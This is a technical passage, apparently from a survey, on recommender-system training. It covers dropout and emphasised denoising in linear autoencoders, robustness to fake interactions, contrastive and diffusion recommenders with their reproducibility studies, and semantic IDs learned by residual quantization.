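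One NeurIPS reviewer of *Autoencoders that don't overfit towards the Identity* (2020) pointed out that dropout is equivalent to a penalty only in the limit of large samples, and thought it perhaps unfair to say that dropout "merely" adds a penalty. Others asked for experiments on non-linear models. Non-linearity matters more for practice, because the derivation needs the average score over damaged rows to equal the score of the complete row. That is generally false for a network with non-linear functions such as the sigmoid, so there the penalty is at best a guide to what dropout does.

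### Why weight decay does worse

Weight decay, the standard penalty in deep learning, penalises the sum of the squares of a model's parameters. In a linear autoencoder with a bottleneck, $B$ is a product $UV^\top$ of encoder and decoder weights. Weight decay penalises $\lVert U\rVert_F^2 + \lVert V\rVert_F^2$, while dropout on the input penalises the product $UV^\top$.

A scalar example shows the difference. If a weight $w$ is the product of $u$ and $v$, the smallest possible value of $u^2+v^2$ is $2|w|$. Weights of 0.5 and 0.01 then incur penalties of 1 and 0.02 under weight decay, but 0.25 and 0.0001 under a squared penalty. Weight decay therefore penalizes weak patterns much more heavily, relative to strong ones, than a squared penalty does, and tends to remove them altogether. For matrices, weight decay becomes the nuclear norm penalty that Li and colleagues blame for the weakness of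 matrix factorization.

Steck measured the effect on linear autoencoders with a bottleneck of 1,000 numbers. The table gives Recall@20, with standard errors of 0.002 for MovieLens-20M and 0.001 for the other datasets.

| Training method | MovieLens-20M | Netflix | Million Song Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 0.345 | 0.326 | 0.200 |
| Squared penalty on $B$, equal for all items | 0.377 | 0.337 | 0.217 |
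| Squared penalty on $B$, larger for popular items | 0.382 | 0.351 | 0.259 |
| Actual random drops | 0.380 | 0.350 | 0.256 |
| Emphasised denoising | 0.389 | 0.362 | 0.263 |

The third and fourth rows nearly agree, as expected from the derivation. Penalising the product accounts for most of the improvement over weight decay on MovieLens-20M, while scaling the penalty by each item's count gives the larger improvement on the song data. All five rows use the same kind of model, yet their MovieLens-20M scores vary by more than the gap between SLIM (0.370) and Mult-VAE (0.395). Comparing a well-regularised network with a linear model trained by weight decay would therefore make the network look better than it is.

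The effect of dropout also depends on which part of the model it is applied to. In matrix factorization, dropout can remove positions of the user and item embeddings during training. Li and colleagues describe this as equivalent to penalising the square of the nuclear norm. This penalty weakens all patterns in the data by the same amount and deletes any weaker than that amount. When a paper reports "dropout" without saying where it was applied, the term may refer to either method.

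### Weighting dropped and kept entries

The last row of the table comes from changing the loss. Plain denoising weights errors on dropped and kept entries equally, although only the dropped ones force the model to learn from other items. Emphasised denoising, which Pascal Vincent and colleagues introduced in 2010, gives errors a weight of $a$ on dropped entries and $b$ on kept ones.

With $b = 0$, only the dropped entries count toward the loss. Whenever the western counts as a target, its own input is missing, so its self-weight has no effect on the loss and copying doesn't help. An implementation needs to make the random draw for the 0s as well, even though dropping a 0 leaves the input unchanged. If only dropped 1s counted, every target would be a 1, and the model could achieve a low loss by giving everything a high score.

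Steck proved what happens in between. Training with weights $a$ and $b$ is the same as minimising the dropout objective with part of each self-weight removed. The share that remains is

$$\frac{b}{ap+b(1-p)} \text{ in the squared error} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\sqrt{ab}}{ap+b(1-p)} \text{ in the penalty.}$$

Both shares are 1 when $a = b$, which is plain dropout, and 0 when $b = 0$. With $a = 1$, $b = 0.25$ and $p = 0.5$, 40% of the self-weight helps reduce the error while 80% counts towards the penalty, so copying still helps, but less than under plain dropout.

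Steck obtained an exact solution for $b = 0$ with the self-weights set to zero. The weights between different items are $-C_{ij}/C_{jj}$, where $C = (G+\Lambda)^{-1}$. This is the EASE formula with the dropout penalty in place of the constant one. At $p = 0.5$, the two penalties are equal for our two films, so the cross-weight is again 0.30.

The two solutions are closely related. Under plain dropout, the cross-weight is $-C_{ij}\Lambda_{jj}$ and the self-weight is $1-C_{jj}\Lambda_{jj}$, so

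$$B_{ij}^{(b=0)} = \frac{B_{ij}^{\text{dropout}}}{1-B_{jj}^{\text{dropout}}}$$

For the films, this is 0.165/(1 − 0.45) = 0.30. Every weight that leads into the western grows by the same factor. When the system scores the western for someone who hasn't watched it, the western's own entry is 0, so its self-weight contributes nothing and the score grows by that factor too. If all items had the same self-weight, removing the copying would leave every ranking of unwatched items unchanged.

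Dividing each score by one minus the item's self-weight can change the ranking when self-weights differ. Suppose plain dropout gives a user a score of 0.20 for one film with a self-weight of 0.10, and 0.18 for another with a self-weight of 0.40. After the division, the scores are 0.22 and 0.30, so the second film now ranks above the first.

If the model also has a constant penalty, preventing copying often raises the scores of popular items more than those of others, which can tilt the list further towards popular items even while Recall improves. With $p = 0.5$ and a constant penalty of 500, an item with 100 viewers that other items hardly help to predict has a self-weight of about 0.14, so preventing copying multiplies its scores by about 1.2. A similar item with 10,000 viewers has a self-weight of 0.49, and its scores almost double.

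In models with a bottleneck, emphasis helps only if the bottleneck is fairly wide. On the Netflix data, Steck found that plain denoising began to do worse than emphasized denoising when the bottleneck reached about 100 numbers. Narrower models can't copy their input well even without emphasis, though they are also less accurate.

### Giving kept entries some weight

Steck's formula covers only $b = 0$. Guo and colleagues solved the problem for every positive $b$, including values above $a$, with a more general objective called DEQL (decoupled expected quadratic loss). They also showed that at $b = 0$ the loss doesn't depend on the self-weights, so setting them to zero, as Steck does, gives one of infinitely many solutions. For any positive $b$, the solution is unique.

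Direct computation would be impractical because it requires inverting a different matrix for each target item, so the total time would grow with the fourth power of the number of items. These matrices differ from a common one only in a single row and column, so Guo and colleagues invert the common matrix once and correct the result for each item. The total time then grows with the third power, as it does for EASE.

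For the two films, with $a = 1$ and $p = 0.5$, the solutions are:

| $b$ | Self-weight | Cross-weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (by choice) | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.165 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.11 |

These are values of $b$ in Steck's notation. Guo and colleagues square their weights, so their $b = 0.5$ corresponds to 0.25 here.

They compared the versions on nine datasets, ranging from 1,006 users and 896 games to 571,353 users and 41,140 songs. All the models below also have a constant squared penalty. The scores are Recall@20. Gowalla, a record of visits to places, appears twice because they tested one version of the dataset on new users and the other on users from the training data.

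| Dataset | Plain dropout ($b = a$) | $b = 0$ | $b > 0$, zero diagonal | $b > 0$, free diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 0.277 | 0.285 | 0.287 | 0.300 |
| Beauty products | 0.133 | 0.132 | 0.139 | 0.139 |
| Gowalla, new users | 0.214 | 0.227 | 0.228 | 0.229 |
| MovieLens-20M | 0.392 | 0.393 | 0.393 | 0.393 |
| Netflix | 0.362 | 0.366 | 0.366 | 0.366 |
| Million Song Data | 0.329 | 0.334 | 0.334 | 0.334 |
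| Amazon-Books | 0.0751 | 0.0711 | 0.0711 | 0.0751 |
| Yelp2018 | 0.0678 | 0.0673 | 0.0672 | 0.0685 |
| Gowalla, known users | 0.184 | 0.184 | 0.184 | 0.185 |

The gains over $b = 0$ are about 5% on games, beauty products and books, and close to zero on the large film and song datasets. Guo and colleagues report that the improvements over other linear models on new users are statistically stable, but some of them don't come from $b$. If the diagonal is fixed at zero, a model can't use an item's own entry, so it makes no difference whether that entry was dropped. Changing $b$ then only rescales the loss relative to the constant penalty. The two middle columns therefore cover the same family of models, and any difference between them must come from the search over settings. On beauty products, this difference accounts for nearly the whole gain.

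The gain on books depends on the diagonal, but plain dropout achieves it too. The clearest evidence for an intermediate $b$ comes from the very small games dataset, where the free diagonal beats all the alternatives by at least 0.013.

Accuracy usually peaked at some $b$ between 0 and $a$. The best value was close to $a$ on Amazon-Books and above $a$ on Yelp2018, so on Yelp2018 errors on visible entries counted for more than errors on hidden ones. Guo and colleagues again point to the unreliable associations in datasets with more items than users, and suspect that models do better on such datasets when they rely less on these associations. Gowalla fits this explanation poorly. The version with known users has 1.37 items per user, between Yelp2018 (1.20) and Amazon-Books (1.74), yet the choice of $b$ hardly matters there.

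It seems at least as likely that the best $b$ depends partly on how much recommending popular items improves results on a given dataset. For a given target item, changing $b$ multiplies all the incoming cross-weights by the same factor, if the constant penalty is adjusted to match. So changing $b$ can't strengthen one association relative to another for the same target. It can only move whole items up or down the ranking, and a larger $b$ lowers those with large self-weights, which are often the popular ones. Comparing the popularity of the recommended items at different values of $b$ would test this explanation.

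Plain dropout and $b = 0$ are sensible to try first, since both have simple exact solutions. Intermediate values of $b$ are worth the extra work mainly if their results differ clearly on validation users.

### Random noise and coordinated noise

Dropping inputs trains a model to work from incomplete histories. The usual accuracy tests also hide interactions at random, and Guo and colleagues think this match between training and testing is one reason the method works. But it also means that a good Recall@20 is evidence of robustness to missing entries, not to false ones.

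Hong, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *SVD-AE*, tested the effect of false entries by adding random interactions to the Gowalla and Yelp2018 data, from 0.5% to 5% of the size of the dataset. They compared four autoencoders with four other models. The autoencoders were Mult-VAE, EASE, a model equivalent to an infinitely wide network, and their own SVD-AE, a linear model that keeps only the strongest patterns in the data. As the noise increased, the accuracy of all four autoencoders remained fairly stable, while matrix factorization with BPR and two graph-based models lost noticeably more accuracy. On Gowalla, however, the first three autoencoders often scored below one of those graph-based models even with the noise.

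Denoising training does not explain this stability. Of the four autoencoders, only Mult-VAE normally drops inputs during training, and EASE was stable without doing so. The most stable of the other models was GF-CF, a graph-based method that also relies partly on the strongest patterns. Hong and colleagues believe this reliance explains its stability.

For EASE, the constant penalty is a likely explanation. Suppose each 0 in the input turned into a 1 with a small probability $r$ during training. This would add a penalty of about $r$ times the number of users to every squared weight, by the same variance argument as for dropout and ignoring a nearly constant shift in each item's score. On MovieLens-20M, with 136,677 users, EASE's penalty of about 500 corresponds to $r = 0.0037$. Over 20,108 films, that is about 74 false films per person, as many as the average person has real ones. A model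 with such a penalty is well suited to handling a few random errors in a user's history.

The noise in the test was also mild. On Gowalla, 5% noise is about 51,000 false visits, or slightly more than one per place, compared with an average of 25 real ones. Random visits rarely put the same two places together in more than one row, so they create hardly any false associations.

Coordinated false entries are different. Suppose a thriller has 10 viewers, none of whom watched the heist film or the western. With $b = 0$ and $p = 0.5$, the weight from the heist film to the western is 0.30, and the weight from the heist film to the thriller is 0. If someone then creates ten fake accounts that have each watched the heist film and the thriller, the western's weight falls to 0.16 and the thriller's rises to 0.26. A real person who has watched only the heist film will now see the thriller ranked above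 the western.

Random drops don't help, because they remove real and fake entries at the same rate. At $p = 0.5$, an average of a quarter of the rows that contain both the heist film and another film will keep the heist film and lose the other in each round of training. That leaves an average of 2.5 fake rows for learning about the thriller and 1.5 real ones for the western. The ratio stays at 10 to 6 for any other $p$. Since restoring the thriller lowers the loss just as restoring any other film does, the model learns the false association in the same way as a true one.

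Yuan and colleagues found a similar gap between random and targeted noise when they added each to the decoder weights of an autoencoder trained on undamaged input. On MovieLens-1M, random noise lowered the share of users with a hit in the top five from 57.1% to 56.9%, while noise calculated to increase the loss as much as possible lowered it to 32%. On FilmTrust, a small film dataset, the targeted noise lowered the share from 81% to 19%.

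Training then continued with this worst-case noise added to the weights. The results on MovieLens-1M depended on how strong the training noise was. The last column shows accuracy under a worst-case disturbance of strength 8.

| Noise strength in training | Hits without disturbance | Hits under disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 59.7% | 45.3% |
| 7 | 58.5% | 53.7% |
| 15 | 56.9% | 55.1% |

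Training with weak noise improved ordinary accuracy but gave little protection. Strong noise gave much more protection but lowered accuracy slightly on MovieLens-1M and more on FilmTrust, where accuracy without any disturbance fell from 81% to 77%. An attacker normally can't edit a model's weights, so these figures don't measure resistance to fake accounts. They do suggest that training should use the kind of disturbance the model will face, and random deletion doesn't closely resemble ten accounts acting together.

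## Contrastive and diffusion training

Contrastive training makes two damaged copies of a user's row, called views, and teaches the model to give them similar embeddings while keeping them apart from the embeddings of other users. Unlike denoising training, it does not teach the model to restore the row. Diffusion training teaches the model to restore the row in a series of small steps.

### The InfoNCE loss

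Let $z'_u$ and $z''_u$ be the embeddings of user $u$'s two views, scaled to length 1. Their dot product is then a similarity between −1 and 1. The usual contrastive objective is the InfoNCE loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCE}} = -\sum_u \log \frac{\exp(z'_u \cdot z''_u/\tau)}{\sum_v \exp(z'_u \cdot z''_v/\tau)}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over all users in the current training batch, including $u$. Items get a loss of the same form. The temperature $\tau$ is a positive number that the designer chooses.

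Suppose Ana's first view has a similarity of 0.9 to her own second view, 0.5 to Ben's, 0.3 to Dev's and −0.2 to Chloe's. At $\tau = 0.2$, the fraction is 0.84 and Ana's loss is 0.17. Training lowers the loss by raising the 0.9 and reducing the other three similarities. The push on each of those three is proportional to that user's share of the denominator, so it is 2.7 times as strong for Ben as for Dev, and 33 times as strong for Ben as for Chloe. At $\tau = 1$, these ratios are only 1.2 and 2.0.

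A low temperature therefore mainly separates users who are already close together. This is risky in collaborative filtering. Ben is close to Ana because they both watched the space documentary, but the loss treats him as a negative example only because he is a different person. So designers usually add InfoNCE with a modest weight to an ordinary recommendation loss such as BPR, which pulls both viewers towards the documentary.

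### Why embeddings spread out

Without any damage to the data, the two views are identical and each user's similarity to themselves is always 1. Training can still reduce the loss, but only by moving different users apart. The table shows the loss for four users with two-dimensional embeddings at $\tau = 0.2$.

| Arrangement of the four users | Loss per user |
|---|---|
| All at the same point | 1.39 |
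| Two pairs at opposite points | 0.69 |
| Evenly spaced around a circle | 0.01 |

The even spacing has the lowest loss even if the users form two pairs with identical tastes. Some spreading is still useful, particularly in graph-based models. These treat the interaction matrix as a graph, with a point for every user and item and a link for every 1. LightGCN, a widely used example, repeatedly replaces each embedding with a weighted average of its neighbours' embeddings. This makes embeddings more alike, and users who share a few very popular items can end up with almost identical ones. InfoNCE counteracts this, but weighting it too heavily would also separate users whose shared tastes the recommender needs.

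### Altering the graph or the embeddings

SGL (self-supervised graph learning), a method from 2021, creates views by removing random links, or whole users and items, from the graph. It then runs the graph model on each damaged copy. Removing a link is the same as dropping a 1 in denoising training, except that it also affects other users' embeddings, because the graph model passes embeddings along the links.

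In the small matrix of four viewers, the link between Ana and the nature series is the only connection between Ana and Ben on one side and Dev and Chloe on the other. If one view omits that link, no information can pass between the two pairs, yet the loss still rewards the model for giving Ana the same embedding in both views. Losing one link matters less for a user with 30, but with a removal rate of 10%, a user who has two links loses at least one of them in 19% of views.

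SimGCL, from 2022, leaves the graph intact and adds a small random vector to the embeddings at each round of averaging. If an embedding has length 1 and the vector has length 0.1, one such addition turns the embedding by less than 6 degrees, so the two views have a similarity of at least 0.98. They are nearly identical, and with identical views the loss only spreads users out. In the experiments reported with SimGCL, SGL also kept most of its advantage when its graph was left undamaged, so the spreading seems to matter more than the damage. SimGCL also avoids the computation needed to build damaged graphs. SGL's removals might still help a service that expects to lose some of its records, since they imitate that loss.

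Benigni, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach (2025) provide limited evidence on SGL in *Diffusion Recommender Models and the Illusion of Progress*. They ran DDRM, a diffusion model that denoises embeddings from another recommender. On Amazon-Books, its Recall@20 was 0.019 with embeddings from matrix factorization, 0.034 with LightGCN and 0.036 with SGL, so the contrastive term added much less than the graph. ItemKNN, a neighbourhood method more than twenty years old that recommends items similar to those a user already has, scored 0.122. The test of SGL is indirect, and DDRM's inventors did not document how they had trained the three sets of embeddings.

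A contrastive model that improves on LightGCN may still do worse than EASE or ItemKNN, and comparing scores across papers can't establish whether it does. Ferrari Dacrema, Benigni and Ferro (2025), in *Reproducibility and Artifact Consistency of the SIGIR 2022 Recommender Systems Papers*, examined ten graph-based papers and found that even results from the same conference in consecutive years were not comparable. A contrastive term makes most sense as an addition to a graph-based recommender that a service already runs, with its temperature and weight tuned on validation users.

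### How DiffRec works

DiffRec appeared in 2023 at SIGIR, a leading conference on information retrieval, and later diffusion recommenders build on it. Its forward process shrinks a user's row slightly at each step and adds random noise from a bell curve:

$$x_t = \sqrt{1-\beta_t}\; x_{t-1} + \sqrt{\beta_t}\;\epsilon_t, \qquad \epsilon_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

where $x_0$ is the recorded row and $\beta_t$ sets the amount of noise in step $t$. The steps combine into a single formula, so training can jump directly to any step:

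$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\; x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon, \qquad \bar\alpha_t = \prod_{s=1}^{t}(1-\beta_s)$$

Ana's row is (1, 1, 0, 0, 0), and $\beta_t = 0.02$. After 5 steps, the 1s average 0.95 and the 0s still average 0, both with a standard deviation of 0.31, so one can usually tell which programmes she watched. After 200 steps, the 1s average 0.13 with a standard deviation of 0.99, and her history has practically disappeared.

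For the reverse process, a neural network receives the noisy row and the step number and outputs an estimate $\hat{x}_0$ of the original. The model then moves back one step by mixing this estimate with the current row:

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}\,(1-\bar\alpha_{t-1})}{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,x_t + \frac{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\beta_t}{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\hat{x}_0$$

This is the average of the exact reverse step if $\hat{x}_0$ is correct. In the example, the step from $t=5$ to $t=4$ adds 80% of the current row to 20% of the estimate. If Ana's noisy value for the cooking contest is 0.10 and the network estimates 0.40, the new value is 0.16. The weights change from step to step. The last step uses only the estimate, and the resulting values are the scores for ranking.

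Training picks a random step, adds that step's noise to the recorded row $x_0$, and compares the network's estimate $\hat{x}_0$ with the original row. In theory, the objective is to minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each learned reverse step and the exact one. When both are Gaussian with the same variance, this divergence reduces to the squared error between $\hat{x}_0$ and $x_0$, multiplied by a weight that depends on the step.

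DiffRec starts from Ana's own row, adds a little noise and then removes it. An image generator normally starts from pure noise, because any plausible picture is acceptable. If DiffRec did the same, it would produce a plausible viewing history that wasn't specific to Ana, since her row is the only input that identifies her. Adding too much noise would cause the same problem by erasing her history.

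Three variants change the input. L-DiffRec clusters the items and compresses each cluster's part of the row before adding noise, T-DiffRec weights interactions by time, and LT-DiffRec does both.

### Re-running the published experiments

Benigni and colleagues tested whether diffusion recommenders are as accurate as their inventors claimed. The first version of their study, from May 2025, covers four models from SIGIR 2023 and 2024:

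- **DiffRec**, with its three variants.
- **CF-Diff**, which gives the reverse process extra information about users and items a few links away in the graph.
- **GiffCF**, which damages a row by smoothing it over a graph of related items.
- **DDRM**, the model that denoises existing embeddings.

The 2026 version counts nine algorithms: four forms of DiffRec, DDRM with three sets of embeddings, and the two remaining models. But *ACM TORS Volume 4, Issue 3* (2026), an overview of the issue in which that version appeared, confirms that they come from the same four papers.

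Benigni and colleagues ran the original code ten times with the published settings. They also tuned 18 older or simpler models, trying up to 50 configurations of each on validation data. The table gives Recall@20 from the 2025 version, with one example for each paper. "Best baseline" means the best of the tuned models in the main tables.

| Model and dataset | Published | Mean of ten runs | ItemKNN | Best baseline |
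|---|---|---|---|---|
| LT-DiffRec, Amazon-Books | 0.1188 | 0.1181 | 0.1525 | 0.1561 (SLIM) |
| CF-Diff, Yelp | 0.0962 | 0.0573 | 0.0612 | 0.0682 (Mult-VAE) |
| GiffCF, MovieLens-1M | 0.1947 | 0.1653 | 0.1625 | 0.1852 (EASE) |
| DDRM with SGL, Amazon-Books with low ratings | 0.0813 | 0.0364 | 0.1216 | 0.1228 (SLIM) |

The LT-DiffRec result replicated almost exactly, but ItemKNN scored far higher. DiffRec's original evaluation included matrix factorization with BPR, which scored only 0.064 here, but no neighbourhood method such as ItemKNN. A model can therefore greatly outperform the baselines in its own paper and still perform worse than a much older method.

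The CF-Diff comparison is less informative. The Yelp data released for CF-Diff has 31,668 users, while the paper lists 54,574, so the published score probably comes from different data.

In the 2026 version, only 25% of the reported results were fully reproducible. Earlier results are broken down by model, but in different units. The 2025 version reports fully or partially reproducing 8 of 17 DiffRec configurations. In *Diffusion Models for Recommendation*, a short summary from September 2025, Benigni and colleagues count 8 of 16 for DiffRec, 1 of 12 metrics for CF-Diff, 1 of 18 for GiffCF and 3 of 36 configurations for DDRM.

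These counts use a strict rule. To pass, a published score must lie within one standard deviation of the mean of the new runs, and that standard deviation must be no more than 2% of the mean. Even an accurately reported score from a single run of a stable model would fail by chance more than a third of the time. On MovieLens-1M, DDRM with matrix factorization failed even though its new Recall@10 was 0.0605 and the published one was 0.0601. The 25% therefore overstates the problem somewhat, but the strictness of the rule can't explain why DDRM's score on Amazon-Books was less than half the published one.

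Both versions include the much-quoted variation of up to 18% between runs. It refers to GiffCF on MovieLens-1M, where Recall@10 averaged 0.106 with a standard deviation of 0.020. The difference between two runs of this model has a standard deviation of 0.028, more than the gap between EASE (0.119) and matrix factorization with BPR (0.093). None of the four original papers reported any measure of variation. Not all diffusion models are this unstable, since DDRM varied very little, as did DiffRec on most datasets.

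One objection is that Benigni and colleagues tuned the baselines thoroughly but mostly left the diffusion models at their published settings. They accept that more tuning might improve those models, and claim only that the original experiments did not establish an advantage. That claim seems well supported. In the abstract of the 2026 version, they go further and state that tuned baselines consistently exceed even the published diffusion scores. The 2025 tables contain exceptions, such as GiffCF's 0.1947 against 0.1852 for EASE, although its inventors wrote that they had tuned their settings on the test data.

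### Varied samples and a fixed answer

Benigni and colleagues also argue that diffusion is a poor match for the usual accuracy test. A diffusion model learns a distribution and can draw many samples from it, but the test compares a single list with the few interactions that researchers held back from one recorded history. It gives no credit for other, equally plausible histories.

Suppose a model correctly assigns probability 0.6 to Ana watching the crime drama next and 0.4 to the cooking contest, and it can recommend only one. Always recommending the drama is right 60% of the time. Choosing at random with those probabilities is right 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. Random sampling makes the recommendations more varied but less accurate, even though the model's probabilities are perfect.

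According to Benigni and colleagues, all four models avoid this loss by suppressing the variety. They start from a lightly corrupted history or embedding, or receive extra input that closely resembles the user's history, rather than drawing samples in the usual sense. On the three clean datasets, DiffRec used 5 steps in two cases and 40 in the third, and GiffCF always used 3. A full diffusion process needs enough steps to destroy the input. With so few, the models are in effect denoising autoencoders that work in several stages.

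Diffusion could still produce good rankings. A model could draw 100 samples for Ana and rank programmes by how often they appear, which would put the drama first about 97% of the time. But this takes 100 times the computation to recover an order that EASE calculates directly. Generating varied histories would be more useful when variety is the goal, as in creating synthetic data, an application Benigni and colleagues suggest.

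They also doubt the common justification that diffusion suits recommendation because interaction records are noisy. Diffusion adds random noise to each cell independently. Errors and gaps in real records depend on what the interface showed people and how they behave, so a model that treats these as random noise may learn to correct the wrong thing.

The results in the DiffRec paper allow a rough check. The paper removes all ratings below 4 to make a clean dataset, then puts them back into the training and validation data to make a noisy one, leaving the test data unchanged. The scores are NDCG@10 on Amazon-Books.

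| Model | Clean | With low ratings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mult-VAE | 0.0527 | 0.0422 | −20% |
| ItemKNN | 0.0743 | 0.0554 | −25% |
| SLIM | 0.0707 | 0.0528 | −25% |
| DiffRec | 0.0450 | 0.0333 | −26% |
| GF-CF | 0.0674 | 0.0396 | −41% |
| Matrix factorization with BPR | 0.0275 | 0.0137 | −50% |

DiffRec lost about as much accuracy as ItemKNN, which has no denoising. GF-CF's result is more surprising, because it was among the steadier models when Hong and colleagues added random interactions to other datasets. The amounts of noise also differ, so the comparison is rough. Still, people usually choose the books they later rate badly, so low ratings follow patterns of taste that random interactions lack. Stability under artificial noise may therefore be a poor predictor of stability under natural noise, for which low ratings are only a proxy.

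### A more favourable benchmark

*Eval4DiRec* is much broader in scope and concludes overall that diffusion has strong potential for recommendation. The framework runs 14 diffusion models in five scenarios: collaborative filtering, predicting the next item in a sequence, recommending items with text, images or sound, recommending places to visit, and transferring preferences from one catalogue to another. It also includes separate tests with noisy data and with missing interactions. Within each scenario, it uses the same data splits for every model. It also records the number of steps and the type of noise, which earlier toolkits often specified only in each model's code.

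For collaborative filtering, the framework compares four diffusion models with only two others, LightGCN and matrix factorization with BPR. It leaves out EASE, SLIM and ItemKNN, so better results for diffusion in this comparison wouldn't contradict Benigni and colleagues, who also found that DiffRec outperformed matrix factorization with BPR on Amazon-Books.

Diffusion may be easier to justify in the other scenarios. DiffCDR, for example, generates an embedding for a user of one catalogue from that person's embedding in another. This gives the model useful information about users with no history in the new catalogue, for whom EASE has no data. Benigni and colleagues did not test such models, and they suggest that diffusion might be better suited to richer data such as text and images. For ranking from an interaction matrix alone, there is currently little reason to choose diffusion over EASE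 or ItemKNN.

### What a fair comparison requires

Earlier kinds of model have had the same problem. *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (2019) found that older or simpler methods outperformed six of seven neural recommenders, and its sequel, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (2019), found no real improvement in 11 of 12. In *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models*, Shehzad, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach (2025) studied models that try to infer a user's intentions and found that at least one traditional model consistently beat each of them.

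Maurizio Ferrari Dacrema and Dietmar Jannach worked on all three studies and the one on diffusion, so the findings are not independent. But other groups have reported similar results. Steffen Rendle and colleagues showed in 2022 that the 2008 method of Hu and colleagues remains competitive when properly tuned, and Aleksandr Milogradskii and colleagues showed the same for BPR in 2024.

Unequal tuning can make one of two equally good models look better. Suppose each model's score varies between settings with a standard deviation of 3%. The best of 50 settings will on average score 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. A researcher who tries 50 settings for the new model and one for the old will therefore typically see a gain of about 7%, which is more than the few percent that many papers claim.

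Tuning has to include embedding size. The DDRM experiments fixed it at 64 for all models "for fair comparison", but Rendle and colleagues needed thousands of dimensions to get the best results from the 2008 method. Using the same size for every model can therefore put some at a disadvantage. The number of diffusion steps also has to be tuned, since DiffRec used 5 on one dataset and 40 on another.

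All tuning must use validation data. Benigni and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which 37% of papers had tuned on the test set. When they retuned GiffCF on validation data, its Recall@20 on MovieLens-1M fell from 0.165 to 0.144. They attribute the fall to test data leaking into the original tuning, but the standard deviations were 0.032 and 0.044, so it could also be due to chance. This is another reason to run each model several times and report the spread.

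The scoring also has to match across models. The GiffCF paper compared its model with a version of DiffRec whose settings had been chosen under a different formula for Recall. Tests should rank the whole catalogue, since ranking the held-out items against a small random sample can change which model comes first.

Finally, researchers should publish the code for tuning and running the baselines along with the code for the new model. None of the four diffusion papers included the baseline code. The later version of the study appeared in *ACM Transactions on Recommender Systems*, which Jannach co-edits. According to *ACM TORS Raises the Bar*, the journal now asks for more rigour in comparisons with baselines.

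Researchers who can train DiffRec also have the computing resources to include a simple baseline such as ItemKNN. On the clean Amazon-Books data, ItemKNN took 71 seconds to train on a CPU, while DiffRec took an average of 2,003 seconds on a GPU. Diffusion is not always the slower option, though. SLIM took about 11 hours to train, and DiffRec produced its recommendations in less than half the time ItemKNN needed.

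## Turning items into short codes by reconstruction

The recommenders described so far give every item a score and sort the catalogue. A generative recommender instead outputs the next item as a short sequence of tokens, much as a language model outputs a sentence. Wang and colleagues list OneRec, from the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, among deployed systems, and *PLUM* (2025) describes one built for YouTube.

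A generative recommender needs a code for each item. With one token per item, the vocabulary would grow with the catalogue. Random codes would keep the vocabulary small, but two similar films would have unrelated codes, so nothing the model learned about one would carry over to the other. A semantic ID is a short code computed from an item's content, so that similar items tend to share tokens. *Recommender Systems with Generative Retrieval* (Rajput, Mehta and colleagues, 2023) introduced semantic IDs to generative recommendation with a model called TIGER. On Amazon beauty products, TIGER's Recall@10 was 0.043 with random codes, 0.053 with codes from random projections of each item's text embedding, and 0.065 with codes learned by reconstruction.

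### Residual quantization

TIGER puts an item's title, price, brand and category into a sentence, which a pre-trained text model converts into a vector of 768 numbers. An encoder compresses this vector to 32 numbers. Residual quantization then turns the result into a code:

1. Find the closest vector in the first codebook, which is a learned list of vectors. Its position in the list is the first token.
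2. Subtract that vector. The remainder is called the residual.
3. Find the vector in the second codebook closest to the residual, subtract it, and continue in the same way through any further codebooks.
4. Add up the chosen vectors and pass the sum to a decoder, which tries to rebuild the original 768 numbers.

The same procedure works for images or sound once a model has converted them into vectors. The example below uses two numbers per item and two codebooks.

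| | Entry 1 | Entry 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First codebook | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Second codebook | (0, 0.5) | (−0.5, 0) |

An item at (0.9, 0.4) has a squared distance of 0.17 from (1, 0) and 1.17 from (0, 1), so its first token is 1. The residual is (−0.1, 0.4), which has a squared distance of 0.02 from (0, 0.5) and 0.32 from (−0.5, 0), so the second token is also 1. The code (1, 1) rebuilds the item as (1, 0.5), with a squared error of 0.02.

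A second item at (0.95, 0.45) leaves a residual of (−0.05, 0.45) and gets the same code. A recommender given only the codes can't distinguish the two items.

The encoder, codebooks and decoder learn together by minimising

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \sum_{d}\Big(\lVert \mathrm{sg}[r_d]-e_d\rVert^2+\beta\,\lVert r_d-\mathrm{sg}[e_d]\rVert^2\Big)$$

where $x$ is the text vector, $\hat{x}$ the decoder's output, $r_d$ the vector that enters level $d$, and $e_d$ the codebook entry chosen there. The symbol sg, for "stop gradient", tells the training procedure to treat the quantity in brackets as fixed. The first term is the reconstruction loss. The second moves each chosen entry towards the vectors it stands for. The third, the commitment loss, moves the encoder's output towards the chosen entry, which discourages it from drifting between entries. In the example, the squared distances at the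 two levels add up to 0.19. With TIGER's $\beta$ of 0.25, the commitment loss is a quarter of that, or 0.0475.

This design is called a residual-quantized variational autoencoder (RQ-VAE). A simpler alternative, residual k-means, has no encoder or decoder. It clusters the text vectors, subtracts each vector's cluster centre and clusters the remainders. *Exploring Bottom-Up Clustering for Creating Semantic IDs* (2026) cites earlier work in which residual k-means outperformed RQ-VAE.

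### From codes to recommendations

The codes now stay fixed while a second model learns to predict them. TIGER's second model is a Transformer, the kind of network used in language models. It reads the codes of everything a user has bought, in order, and outputs the next code one token at a time:

$$p(c \mid \text{history}) = \prod_{\ell} p(c_\ell \mid \text{history}, c_1, \dots, c_{\ell-1})$$

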